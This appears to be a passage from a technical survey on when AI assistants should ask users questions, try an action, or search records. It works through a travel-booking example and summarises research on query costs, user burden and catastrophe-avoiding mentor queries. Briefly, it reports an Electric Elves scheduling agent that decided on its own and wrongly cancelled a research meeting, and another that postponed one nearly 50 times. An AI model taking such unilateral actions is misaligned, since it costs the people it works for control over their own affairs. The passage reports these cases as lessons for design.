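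The threshold of 6 rises if Rob learns less from a trial than from an answer. Suppose Alice's feelings about early flights become clear only after three of them. Rob then expects to lose 18 by trying, so it should ask if asking would lose less than 18. The threshold is also 18 if Rob is considering three separate changes to her travel, each with the same chances and rewards, and one question can settle all three while each trial settles only one. In both cases, the advantage of asking is that one answer replaces three trials, and this advantage stays the same however many more trips she makes.

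### When the answer may be wrong

The horizon matters again once answers are unreliable. Suppose Alice's answer is right 90% of the time, whether she likes early flights or not. Rob can ask only once, with a penalty of 1 for asking. After she answers, Rob can still try an early flight and learn from her reaction, so the value of asking now includes the value of what Rob learns from later trials.

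A mistaken yes does little harm. With a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, Alice dislikes early flights but says yes. Rob then books one, sees her reaction and stops, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. A mistaken no is worse, because Rob leaves her flights alone and never discovers the error. This happens with a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and it loses 10 on every trip. As long as Rob follows a no, asking is worth

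$$0.63 \times 10N - 0.6 - 1 = 6.3N - 1.6 .$$

Trying at once is still worth $7N - 6$.

| Trips | Ask first | Try at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 15 |
| 6 | 36.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 42.5 | 43 |
| 8 | 49 | 50 |

Asking is better for up to six trips, and trying is better from the seventh. If $r$ is the probability that the answer is right, and Rob would follow either answer, asking beats trying when

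$$c < r\,(1-p)\,l - (1-r)\,p\,g\,N .$$

The first term is the loss Rob avoids when a correct no prevents a bad trial. The second is the reward Rob gives up after a mistaken no, and only this term grows with the horizon. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is $5.4 - 0.7N$. Over a long enough horizon, a conclusive trial is therefore better than a single unreliable answer, even if the answer has a very low price.

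At eight trips, a no from Alice should no longer stop Rob from trying an early flight. The answer lowers the probability that she likes early flights from 70% to about 21%, but eight good trips would be worth 80 and a failed trial loses only 20, so trying is still worth about 0.6 on average. Because Rob would book an early flight whatever Alice said, asking cannot improve its choice and leaves it worse off by exactly 1, the penalty for asking.

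*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same principle to test language-model agents. An agent plans with incomplete records and can question someone who knows the missing facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each fact, so nobody has to judge whether a question was useful. As a control, the test also includes facts that don't change the best plan.

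The comparison depends heavily on limiting Rob to one question. If he could ask again after a no, at the same price, and the second answer were just as reliable even if the first was mistaken, asking would remain better value than a trial for up to 50 trips. But if Alice said no because she misunderstood the question, she would probably misunderstand it again. A trial avoids that problem because she reacts to the flight itself.

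### When a trial loses on average

Now suppose an early flight Alice dislikes is worth −30 and getting a truthful answer subtracts 10 from the total. For a single trip, booking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 and asking is worth 7 − 10 = −3. Rob should do neither, since doing nothing is worth 0.

With two trips, trying is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 and asking is worth 14 − 10 = 4, so Rob should book an early flight. The first booking loses 2 on average, but the second trip gains 7 on average because Rob repeats the booking only if Alice liked it. In general, a conclusive trial is better than doing nothing when $N\,p\,g > (1-p)\,l$, because Rob collects the gain in every round if Alice likes the option but takes the loss only once if she doesn't.

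An agent that judged each action by its immediate reward would never make this trial. An agent that compared asking only with leaving the flights alone would ask, because 4 is more than 0, even though trying was worth 5. The chance to try lowers the most Rob should give up for the answer from 14 to 9, which is the expected loss from the trial.

This comparison assumes that the harm ends when Rob stops. If one bad trip led Alice to stop using Rob, the loss would last for the rest of the horizon, as it does after a mistaken no.

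### Expected Myopic Gain

Expected Myopic Gain, an early method for deciding whether to ask a question or act alone, leaves out what the agent could learn by trying. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) introduced it for agents such as robotic vehicles, whose human operators cannot supervise them all the time. The agent has a probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes, and may be unsure about the rewards, where its actions lead, or both.

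Let $\pi_b$ be the best policy under the agent's current belief $b$, and let $b_y$ be its belief after it asks question $q$ and hears answer $y$. The gain from that answer is

$$\text{Gain}(q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{b_y}\!\left[V^{\pi_{b_y}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{b_y}\!\left[V^{\pi_b}\right].$$

The agent averages this gain over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. It then asks the question whose average gain exceeds the burden of asking it by the most. If no question's average gain exceeds that burden, the agent acts without asking.

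Both terms use Rob's belief after the answer, so bad news does not count as a loss. In the earlier case where a disliked flight is worth −20, suppose Alice will make ten trips. Before asking, Rob expects a total of 10 from booking early flights every time. If she says no, its expected total falls to 0, but the answer still gains 200 because the old policy would have earned −200. A yes doesn't change what Rob books, so its gain is 0. The average gain over the two answers is 0.3 × 200 = 60.

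Cohn and colleagues proved that the method chooses the best question under two conditions: the agent can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and it commits to a fixed policy after the answer. Rob breaks the second condition if it can learn from Alice's reactions. Using this method, Rob would accept a loss of up to 60 to get her answer, although one trial would give it the same information at an expected loss of 6. In the two-trip case with a loss of 30, Rob would ask even though trying is better.

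The experiments used two small environments. In one, the agent made two moves through a branching tree and finished in one of four end states. In the other, it crossed a nine-square grid to reach a goal. The agent could ask about the objective, by requesting the reward in one state, or about the world, by requesting the probabilities of where one action would lead. The simulated operator always answered correctly. To measure the value of a question, the researchers drew 10,000 possible environments from the agent's prior and compared its reward with and without the answer. They repeated this ten times.

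When the conditions held, the method came close to the best available choice. In the grid, its reward questions added 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for random questions and 1.34 for the best single question, identified afterward from the results. In the tree, the gains were smaller, at 0.058 for the method, 0.053 for random questions and 0.059 for the best one. There the agent asked about the end state it had the most control over reaching or avoiding.

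The researchers then broke the second condition by giving the agent extra, randomly chosen information after it had asked. For questions about where actions lead in the tree, the method had calculated a gain of 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when the agent received one further piece of information, and 0.0121 when it received two. The method still tended to choose a good question, but it overestimated the question's value. This was a mild test, because the extra information only sometimes overlapped with what the question revealed. In the early-flight example, the trial reveals exactly what the question would, and the error is much larger.

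Breaking the first condition did less harm. The agent asked two questions, choosing the second after hearing the first answer. For rewards in the grid, the two answers together added 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best pair of questions fixed in advance. In two of the other three tests, the fixed pair was slightly better. Although the agent could adapt its second question, it did not choose the first with the second in mind.

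In 2011, Cohn, Durfee and Singh extended the method in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* to questions about what the operator would do in a given state, which people find natural to answer. The agent had to infer the operator's rewards from the answer. They compared the method with Active Sampling, which asks about the state where the agent is least sure what the operator would do. They tested both on a 21-by-21 grid with two centres, each of which could attract or repel, and 2,500 possible reward functions.

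The horizon affected which questions were worth asking. With a discount factor of 0.2, which makes distant rewards almost irrelevant, the best questions were about squares near the start. Active Sampling did not favor those squares and did about as well as asking at random. At 0.99, Active Sampling did better than Expected Myopic Gain on the fourth and fifth questions. At 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead again. The agent would spend most of its time near a goal, so it asked mostly about that region and little about hazards along the way.

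In a shorter version of the paper, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) tested both methods on a simulated highway. Expected Myopic Gain did better choosing among 16 candidate questions than Active Sampling did choosing among 1,024, although it needed much more computation per question. They also point out that Active Sampling measures uncertainty, which isn't in the same units as the query price, so the agent can use it to rank questions but not to decide whether to ask one.

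### Saving a question for later

So far, Rob has only chosen whether to ask before the first trip, but it could also act for a while and ask later. In the tree environment, Cohn and colleagues found that an agent that must ask before moving should ask about an action in one of the two middle states. Its first move takes it to that state only half the time, and otherwise the answer is useless. If it moves first, it can ask about the state it has reached.

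They turned this into a rule. The agent compares the best policies under every possible answer, and if all of them begin with the same action, it takes that action and reconsiders the question afterward. For questions about where actions lead in the grid, the rule raised the average gain from 0.72 to 0.87. It made no difference for questions about rewards, because the agent needed to know something about the rewards before it chose a route. Waiting to ask is therefore less useful when the answer affects the first action, as it does for Rob.

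An agent can benefit from trying options before it asks a question, even when asking carries no penalty. Sattarifard (2024), in *To Ask or Explore*, studied a bandit problem in which each option either succeeds or fails. The agent sees the result of every trial and has one chance to ask about a single option, which it puts to an adviser who knows the true success rates. The thesis derives which option to ask about and when, and finds cases in which the agent should try some options first. The results can show which option to ask about. For example, if two options look equally good at first and one fails repeatedly, the agent may do better to ask about the other.

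Schur and colleagues found earlier that an agent loses nothing by making all its paid observations first. That result doesn't apply here, because Sattarifard's agent also learns from the rounds in which it doesn't ask.

When an agent can ask only a limited number of questions, it has a reason to save them, even if asking has no other downside. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026), the agent can ask at most $k$ times across all rounds. In each round, it either chooses an option and sees the reward or uses a query to find out which option will earn the most in that round. Using a query now leaves one fewer for later, so the agent should ask only when the answer is worth more now than it would be in a later round.

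### Exploring, exploiting and asking a teacher

Some agents must choose repeatedly between asking and trying while they are still learning what their actions do. In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Vandenhof (2020) adds an action to an ordinary Markov decision process that lets the agent consult a teacher in any state for a fixed penalty. At each step, the agent can exploit what it knows, explore an action it is unsure about, or ask for advice. For Rob, these would mean leaving the flights alone, booking an early one, or asking Alice.

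Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, uses the value of information to compare the three options on the same scale. It credits both exploring and asking for improving later decisions, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The algorithm builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. Expected Myopic Gain compares asking a question with following a fixed policy, whereas VOE/Q also compares asking with actions the agent takes to learn.

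Vandenhof tested the algorithm in a maze and in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. It did substantially better than many other exploration methods without a teacher. When a teacher was available, it outperformed the methods it was compared with, and the agent collected more total reward than it could through ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

These results concern an agent that can see its own rewards, unlike the agents of Krueger and colleagues, which take a penalty to see them. The teacher's advice replaced some of the agent's practice. Instead of asking, an assistant like Rob can try something and see how the person reacts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected, for assistants that follow instructions. If the action is final, a correction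 comes too late to help, as in the single-trip example, where Rob should ask if the penalty for asking is below 6.

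## What makes a question expensive?

So far the query price $c$ has been a single number that Rob subtracts from the total. In practice it has several parts, and some of them fall on people other than the one who answers. Suppose Rob messages Alice during a meeting to ask whether she wants an early flight. She has to stop following the meeting, read the message and think of an answer. While Rob waits, the fare may rise. If other agents also work for Alice, their questions wait until she has dealt with Rob's. For one question,

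$$c = c_{\text{interrupt}} + c_{\text{read}} + c_{\text{answer}} + w\,\mathbb{E}[D] + c_{\text{displaced}} ,$$

where $w$ is the loss from each hour of delay, $D$ is the number of hours until Alice answers, and the last term is what the other tasks lose because her attention is on Rob's.

The largest loss from asking may come from waiting for an answer, which may have little to do with the question itself. If there is a 50% chance that Alice checks her messages in any given hour, Rob should expect to wait two hours. If each hour of waiting loses 1, asking loses an average of 2 through delay, even if Alice can read and answer the message in seconds.

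### Early models of the price

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then set up an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

This rule produces two probability thresholds. Below the lower one the program does nothing, above the upper one it acts, and in between it asks. For a single early flight, which gains 10 if Alice likes it and loses 20 if she doesn't, Rob should ask when the probability $p$ that she likes it satisfies

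$$\frac{c}{10} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{20} .$$

At a price of 2, Rob should ask whenever $p$ is between 20% and 90%. At a price of 6, the range shrinks to between 60% and 70%, and above about 6.7 Rob should never ask.

Horvitz argued that these thresholds should move with the user's attention, because an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else. He recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly.

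*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) is mainly about the problem of waiting for an answer. The researchers' group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each person a software agent to reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user for presentations. The first version learned which decisions to hand to its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself, whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. One agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

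Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. Suppose an agent asks its user and takes the decision back at time $T$ if there is no reply. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant over time, the plan is worth

$$\int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \Pr(\text{no reply by } T)\,[Q_A - W(T)] ,$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the loss to the whole team from leaving the matter open until $t$. A slow reply is worth waiting for if the user would decide much better than the agent and the delay does little harm. The agent could also buy time by postponing the meeting. It had to plan this too, because an earlier version had postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

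### Searching the records first

Rob can sometimes learn what Alice wants by searching her records, without interrupting her or putting her on a flight she may dislike. Her old emails may contain complaints about early departures, or her calendar may show that she never schedules anything before ten. Searching takes computing time and may turn up nothing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out when an agent should search, ask, or get on with other work.

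In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact. It also has some work that doesn't depend on that fact, such as comparing hotel prices before it knows which day Alice wants to arrive. In each period, the agent can search once or do one unit of this other work, even while a question is waiting. The person is available in randomly chosen periods and can answer one question in each.

Four things add to the total cost: each period a task remains unfinished, each search, each notification that an agent has a question, and each answer. Notifications and answers are counted separately because an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the fact in the meantime. The person has then been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

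Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let $h$ be the probability that the records contain the fact, and $f$ the probability that one search finds it if they do. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{h f (1-f)^k}{1-h+h(1-f)^k} .$$

With $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

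When the agent has finished its other work and can only search or wait, the best policy sets two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for asking and one for ending the search after asking. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available in half of the periods. Once the agent has asked, a successful search avoids the answer and an expected two periods of waiting, a total penalty of 3. Another search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3.3%, so the agent stops after five failures.

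The other threshold depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three. At 60, the agent should ask only after six failures. In that case it searches for longer than it would if it had already sent a question and were waiting for the answer, because a successful search before asking also avoids the penalty.

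### Working while the question waits

Wang and colleagues show that having plenty of other work can give an agent more reason to ask soon. Suppose a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and Alice is available in half of the periods. There is a 50% chance her records contain the fact Rob needs, and one search will show whether they do.

If Rob has nothing else to do, it should search first. Searching costs 1.1, including the period it takes. Half the time the search fails, and asking then costs another 4: 1 for the notification, 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. If Rob asks first and searches only when Alice is unavailable, the expected total is 3.3.

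Suppose Rob also has one unit of other work. Searching first costs 3.6, because it delays that work by a period. Asking first costs 3.55, because Alice may answer while Rob works. Rob should ask at once, which raises the probability that Alice has to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues also examined cases in which an agent can search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the settings they tried, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy.

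The switch depends on Rob being able to search after asking. If Rob had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4 and Rob should search first. An interface that lets agents withdraw questions can therefore lead to more questions but a lower total cost, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

### One person, many agents

When Alice answers one agent, the others have to wait. Suppose two agents need only her answer, and she is available in half of the periods. The agent she answers second waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1, she should answer the more urgent question first, and the delay then reduces the other task's value by 2 on average.

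Wang and colleagues prove that answering the highest-priority question is not always Alice's best choice, however each agent calculates the priority of its own question. In their example, the person can answer one question per period. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of resolving A and a 10% chance of resolving B, while only the person can resolve C.

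When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected total is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because the expected total is 7.360, compared with 7.650 for answering A first. A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. Neither A nor B has changed, so a score based on each task alone cannot give the right order in both cases.

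Finding the best joint plan soon becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the person, which shows how much sharing adds to the pair's cost. The policy estimates the total cost of each possible next step by adding the tasks' separate costs and the extra costs for all pairs, then chooses the step with the lowest estimate. When no search can succeed any more, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

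The researchers tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% in the worst case. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of this advantage comes from weighing searching against asking within each task. A simpler version of the policy that did this but ignored competition for the person's attention was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. Competition matters more when one person serves many agents. The full policy saved 2.3% relative to the simpler version with four tasks, and 12.1% with 48. These simulations test how well the policy solves the model, but because they follow the model's own assumptions, they can't test whether the model describes people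 well.

In a case study, AI agents running on gpt-6.1-sol had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by a deadline the buyer hadn't stated. The agents could ask a scripted buyer or search packets of documents, most of which were outdated or about other purchases. They made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices, and they always recognised whether a packet contained the real deadline.

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the buyer was always available and searching was expensive. Accounting for competition for attention helped most when searching was expensive and the buyer was available only a quarter of the time. It saved 11.2% there compared with the version that ignored competition, but the saving varied widely between groups of tasks, and there were only ten groups.

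The model leaves out the choice between asking and trying, because its agents never act on a guess. If Alice could easily change a flight, booking one on a guess might be better than searching or asking. The model also assumes that every answer and successful search is correct. An old email is evidence of what Alice wanted when she wrote it, but she may have changed her mind since.

### Measuring the burden on people

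Part of the burden of an agent's questions is having to be ready for them, which can interrupt people even when the agent asks nothing. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used AI agents daily. The agents often ran for several minutes, and users couldn't predict when one would finish or need their input. Ten participants often watched the agent work, which felt like wasted time. Eleven described switching to other work, and seven to their phones or social media, which broke up their attention.

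Pu and colleagues then gave 16 people a side chat in which they could think about the task while the main agent worked. The participants felt less distracted and spent less time away from the task, but reported a higher mental workload. An assistant that makes waiting more productive may therefore add to the effort of reading and thinking.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden of the questions themselves. They give each question a score of

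$$1 + e + v ,$$

where $e$ measures how hard the message is to read and $v$ how avoidable the question is, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look the answer up. A language model assigns both scores.

To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions and the annotators saw a difference, they judged the higher-scoring one more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone matched their judgments 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions matched 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. Avoidable questions seem to tire people more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading simulated conversations, not answering questions during their own work.

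The researchers then limited how many questions agents could ask in simulated customer service. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Across eight language models, limits of one, two and three questions reduced the burden by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward they had gained from asking. Their total reward fell by much less, because they could earn most of it without asking.

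### How much do the answers recover?

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measured what users get for their effort. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. An assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of hidden details it recovered.

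| What the simulated user puts up with | Hidden details the trained assistant recovered |
|---|---|
| No questions | 13.6% |
| May stop early; the assistant decides how much to ask | 61.9% |
| May stop early; up to one question per hidden detail | 69.1% |
| Answers one question per hidden detail | 78.2% |

Before training, the same model recovered 14.8% without questions and only 27.7% with one answered question per hidden detail. Training barely changed how well it guessed, but it made each question far more useful. The first questions also produced most of the gain. Users who could stop early answered roughly two thirds of the questions on average, and the trained assistant still achieved about 86% of the improvement it made with fully patient users.

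When the trained assistant could decide for itself when to stop, it stopped too soon, asking fewer questions than there were hidden details even when the simulated user would have answered more. During training, its reward depended only on the details it recovered, with no penalty for asking. It had also always asked a set number of questions, so it never practiced deciding when to stop.

In one study, 76 people each tried to reproduce a picture with an assistant's help and could stop answering its questions at any time. The trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained one. Its users answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, and each round took 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267.

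The burden fell by 43% measured in questions and by 18% measured in time, but rose by 37% measured in words. The researchers did not measure how mentally demanding the participants found the task, so these figures don't show whether the burden fell overall.

### Who sets the price?

An agent can compare a question with a trial only if someone converts the user's time and effort into units of reward. In most studies, the researchers simply choose a number. Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount of reward for every question, so ten questions reduce the total ten times as much as one. They acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort accurately is an unsolved problem.

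They tested their value-of-information rule on choosing flights and shopping online, as well as on guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses. In the flight task, the assistant saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it asked 1.5 questions on average and scored 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the best fixed number of questions. In the shopping task, it scored 0.60, the same as an assistant with a well-chosen confidence threshold.

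An assistant that uses the correct penalty for asking a question can still ask too few. In the flight task, when the true penalty was 0.05 per question, the assistant that used this value asked 0.8 questions on average and scored 0.25. An assistant that acted as if the penalty were only 0.01 asked 1.5 and scored 0.28. The first assistant apparently underestimated the value of the answers, perhaps because the method looks only one question ahead. In the shopping task, the assistant that used the correct penalty did better, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.49.

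When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to customer service, it did not reduce the burden on users. Their version weighed the burden of asking a question against the information it would provide, rather than how much that information would improve the result, so this was not a direct test of the original rule.

Zhang and colleagues report how heavily burden must be weighted for the better policy to change, rather than choosing a single weight. On a scale where full success is worth 100 points, questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 points for each unit of burden. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit is better off with a limit of three questions than with no limit. The study doesn't establish how many users would make that trade.

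A wrong price does harm only if it changes what the agent does. In the early-flight example with a single trip, Rob should ask if the price is below 6. If the true price is 1 but Rob's designer has set it at 8, Rob books without asking, and Alice takes an expected loss of 6 to save 1. A price set too high thus lets Rob learn by trial while Alice bears the losses, and it also removes his reason to propose a booking and wait for her decision. If the true price is 10 but the designer has set it at 1, Rob asks, and Alice gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 6.

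When one person uses many agents, a penalty for asking that is right for one question can be too low for all the questions together. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 48 tasks, agents that ignored the effect of their questions on other tasks needed about five more answers from the person than agents that took it into account. A designer who sets the penalty for each agent separately would miss this part of the burden, which depends on how many other agents the person is using.

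Users can decide, at least roughly, how burdensome a question is. LookOut let them enter the utilities of outcomes or choose the two probability thresholds directly. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants decided after each question whether another was worth answering. They were paid for their time and could earn a bonus for good results, so they may have been more patient than someone using an assistant at work.

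Some users of Electric Elves wanted to make certain decisions themselves, regardless of what the agent calculated. The researchers let them add rules that forced the agent to hand over control or prevented it from taking particular actions. Alice could use such a rule to make Rob ask before it cancels any meeting, without having to say what her time is worth.

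## What changes when a trial can do lasting damage?

In the early-flight example, a disliked flight did no harm after the trip ended, so when answers were truthful, the horizon did not affect whether Rob should ask or try. Now suppose Rob also books her hotels and trains, which is worth 5 per trip, and she stops using Rob after one early flight she dislikes. As before, she likes early flights with probability 0.7, and each one is worth 10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't.

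If Rob asks first and Alice answers truthfully, it keeps the other work whatever she says, and its expected total over $N$ trips is $12N - c$. If Rob tries an early flight first, that trip is worth 1 + 5 = 6. Each later trip is then worth 15 with probability 0.7, and otherwise Rob earns nothing more, so the expected total is $6 + 10.5(N-1)$. Asking is better when

$$c < 6 + 1.5(N-1) .$$

The 6 is the expected loss from the trial itself, as before. The new second term accounts for the 0.3 probability of losing 5 on every remaining trip. Asking is still worth a loss of up to 6 for a single trip, but this limit rises to 21 for 11 trips.

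A long horizon can favour asking even when answers are unreliable. If the other work is worth $w$ per trip, the earlier condition for asking when answers are right with probability $r$ becomes

$$c < r(1-p)\,[\,l + w(N-1)\,] - (1-r)\,p\,g\,N ,$$

which comes to $4.7 + 0.65(N-1)$ for an answer that is right 90% of the time.

| Trips | Highest price, truthful answer | Highest price, 90% reliable answer | The same, if the harm ends with the trip |
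|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 11 | 21 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 51 | 81 | 37.2 | 0 |

A mistaken no still loses 10 on every trip, but a correct no now also saves 5 on every later trip, and with these numbers the saving is larger. Trying again is still better over a long enough horizon if the answers are right less than about 82% of the time, or if they are right 90% of the time but the other work is worth less than about 2.6 per trip.

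Rob should also give more weight to Alice's refusal. When the harm ended with the trip, Rob did better over eight trips by trying an early flight even after Alice had said no. If the harm lasts, Rob should accept her refusal however many trips there are, because each extra trip adds about 2.1 to the expected gain from trying and about 4 to the expected loss.

Greater damage can remove the reason for a trial. Suppose the other work is worth 30 per trip and Rob has no way to ask. With two trips left, an early flight has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × (20 + 30) = −1. With one trip left, the expected value is 1. Rob should therefore wait to try an early flight until the last trip, when it can no longer use what it learns.

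### When the chances multiply

In this example, good trips can still offset bad ones in the total. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable harm, which no later success can offset. In the paper, "catastrophe" means any such harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

In each round of their model, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or queries a mentor. The mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon $T$ is the product of these payoffs, and regret is the mentor's overall probability minus the agent's:

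$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t) ,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

Small risks compound quickly when the chances of avoiding catastrophe are multiplied across rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent can keep making mistakes as long as its average regret per round shrinks to zero, but here its total regret has to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

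The agent never observes the payoffs, as in bandit problems with hidden rewards. Similarly, after an operation that goes well, a surgeon usually can't tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. Since the agent can't find out how good an action was by taking it, it can only learn from the mentor.

To use that advice in a new situation, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*: copying what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$. Formally, for some constant $L$,

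$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

### Why occasional queries can fail

Plaut and colleagues first show that if an agent queries the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the situations in advance.

The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe and the other carries some risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other. If there are many more sections than queries,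 the agent has to guess in most of them.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and $L$ is 1. At least 90% of the rounds fall in sections where the agent never asks, and it guesses wrong in about half of those, or 450,000. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over that many wrong actions the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 70,000.

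The number of sections can't be too large, because narrower sections also make each mistake less dangerous. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong in every round would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof works because there can always be more sections than queries but still few enough for the mistakes to matter.

### When the agent can ask less and less

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern, so advice about one section can't help with another. The second result covers mentors whose policies come from a class simple enough to learn. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. If every policy in the class takes one action below some cutoff and the other action above it, the VC dimension is 1. In the negative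 proof, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of querying both fall to zero if the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Both also fall to zero when an adversary chooses the situations, if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of how hard it is to learn.

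The algorithm limits both the number of mistakes and the danger of each one. It keeps mistakes rare by giving a weight to every candidate policy, querying the mentor at random times, and lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before it acts, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby situation, and queries the mentor if not. Local generalisation means that any remaining mistake can't be much more dangerous than the mentor's own choice.

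When situations lie on a line, the algorithm makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes over $T$ rounds, and each adds a risk of about $T^{-2/3}$, so the total added risk is about $T^{-1/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, or about 1% in total.

The agent also makes about $T^{5/6}$ queries, or 100,000 in a million rounds. The theorem treats safety and queries as separate goals, so it can't be used to decide whether this much asking is worthwhile. If an agent that didn't ask would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the queries are worthwhile when the catastrophe would be more than about 100,000 times as bad as making one query. That may easily be true for a surgical robot, but it isn't for an assistant whose worst mistake is losing a customer.

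### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent that avoids catastrophe can still be useless, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process where some moves can't be undone.

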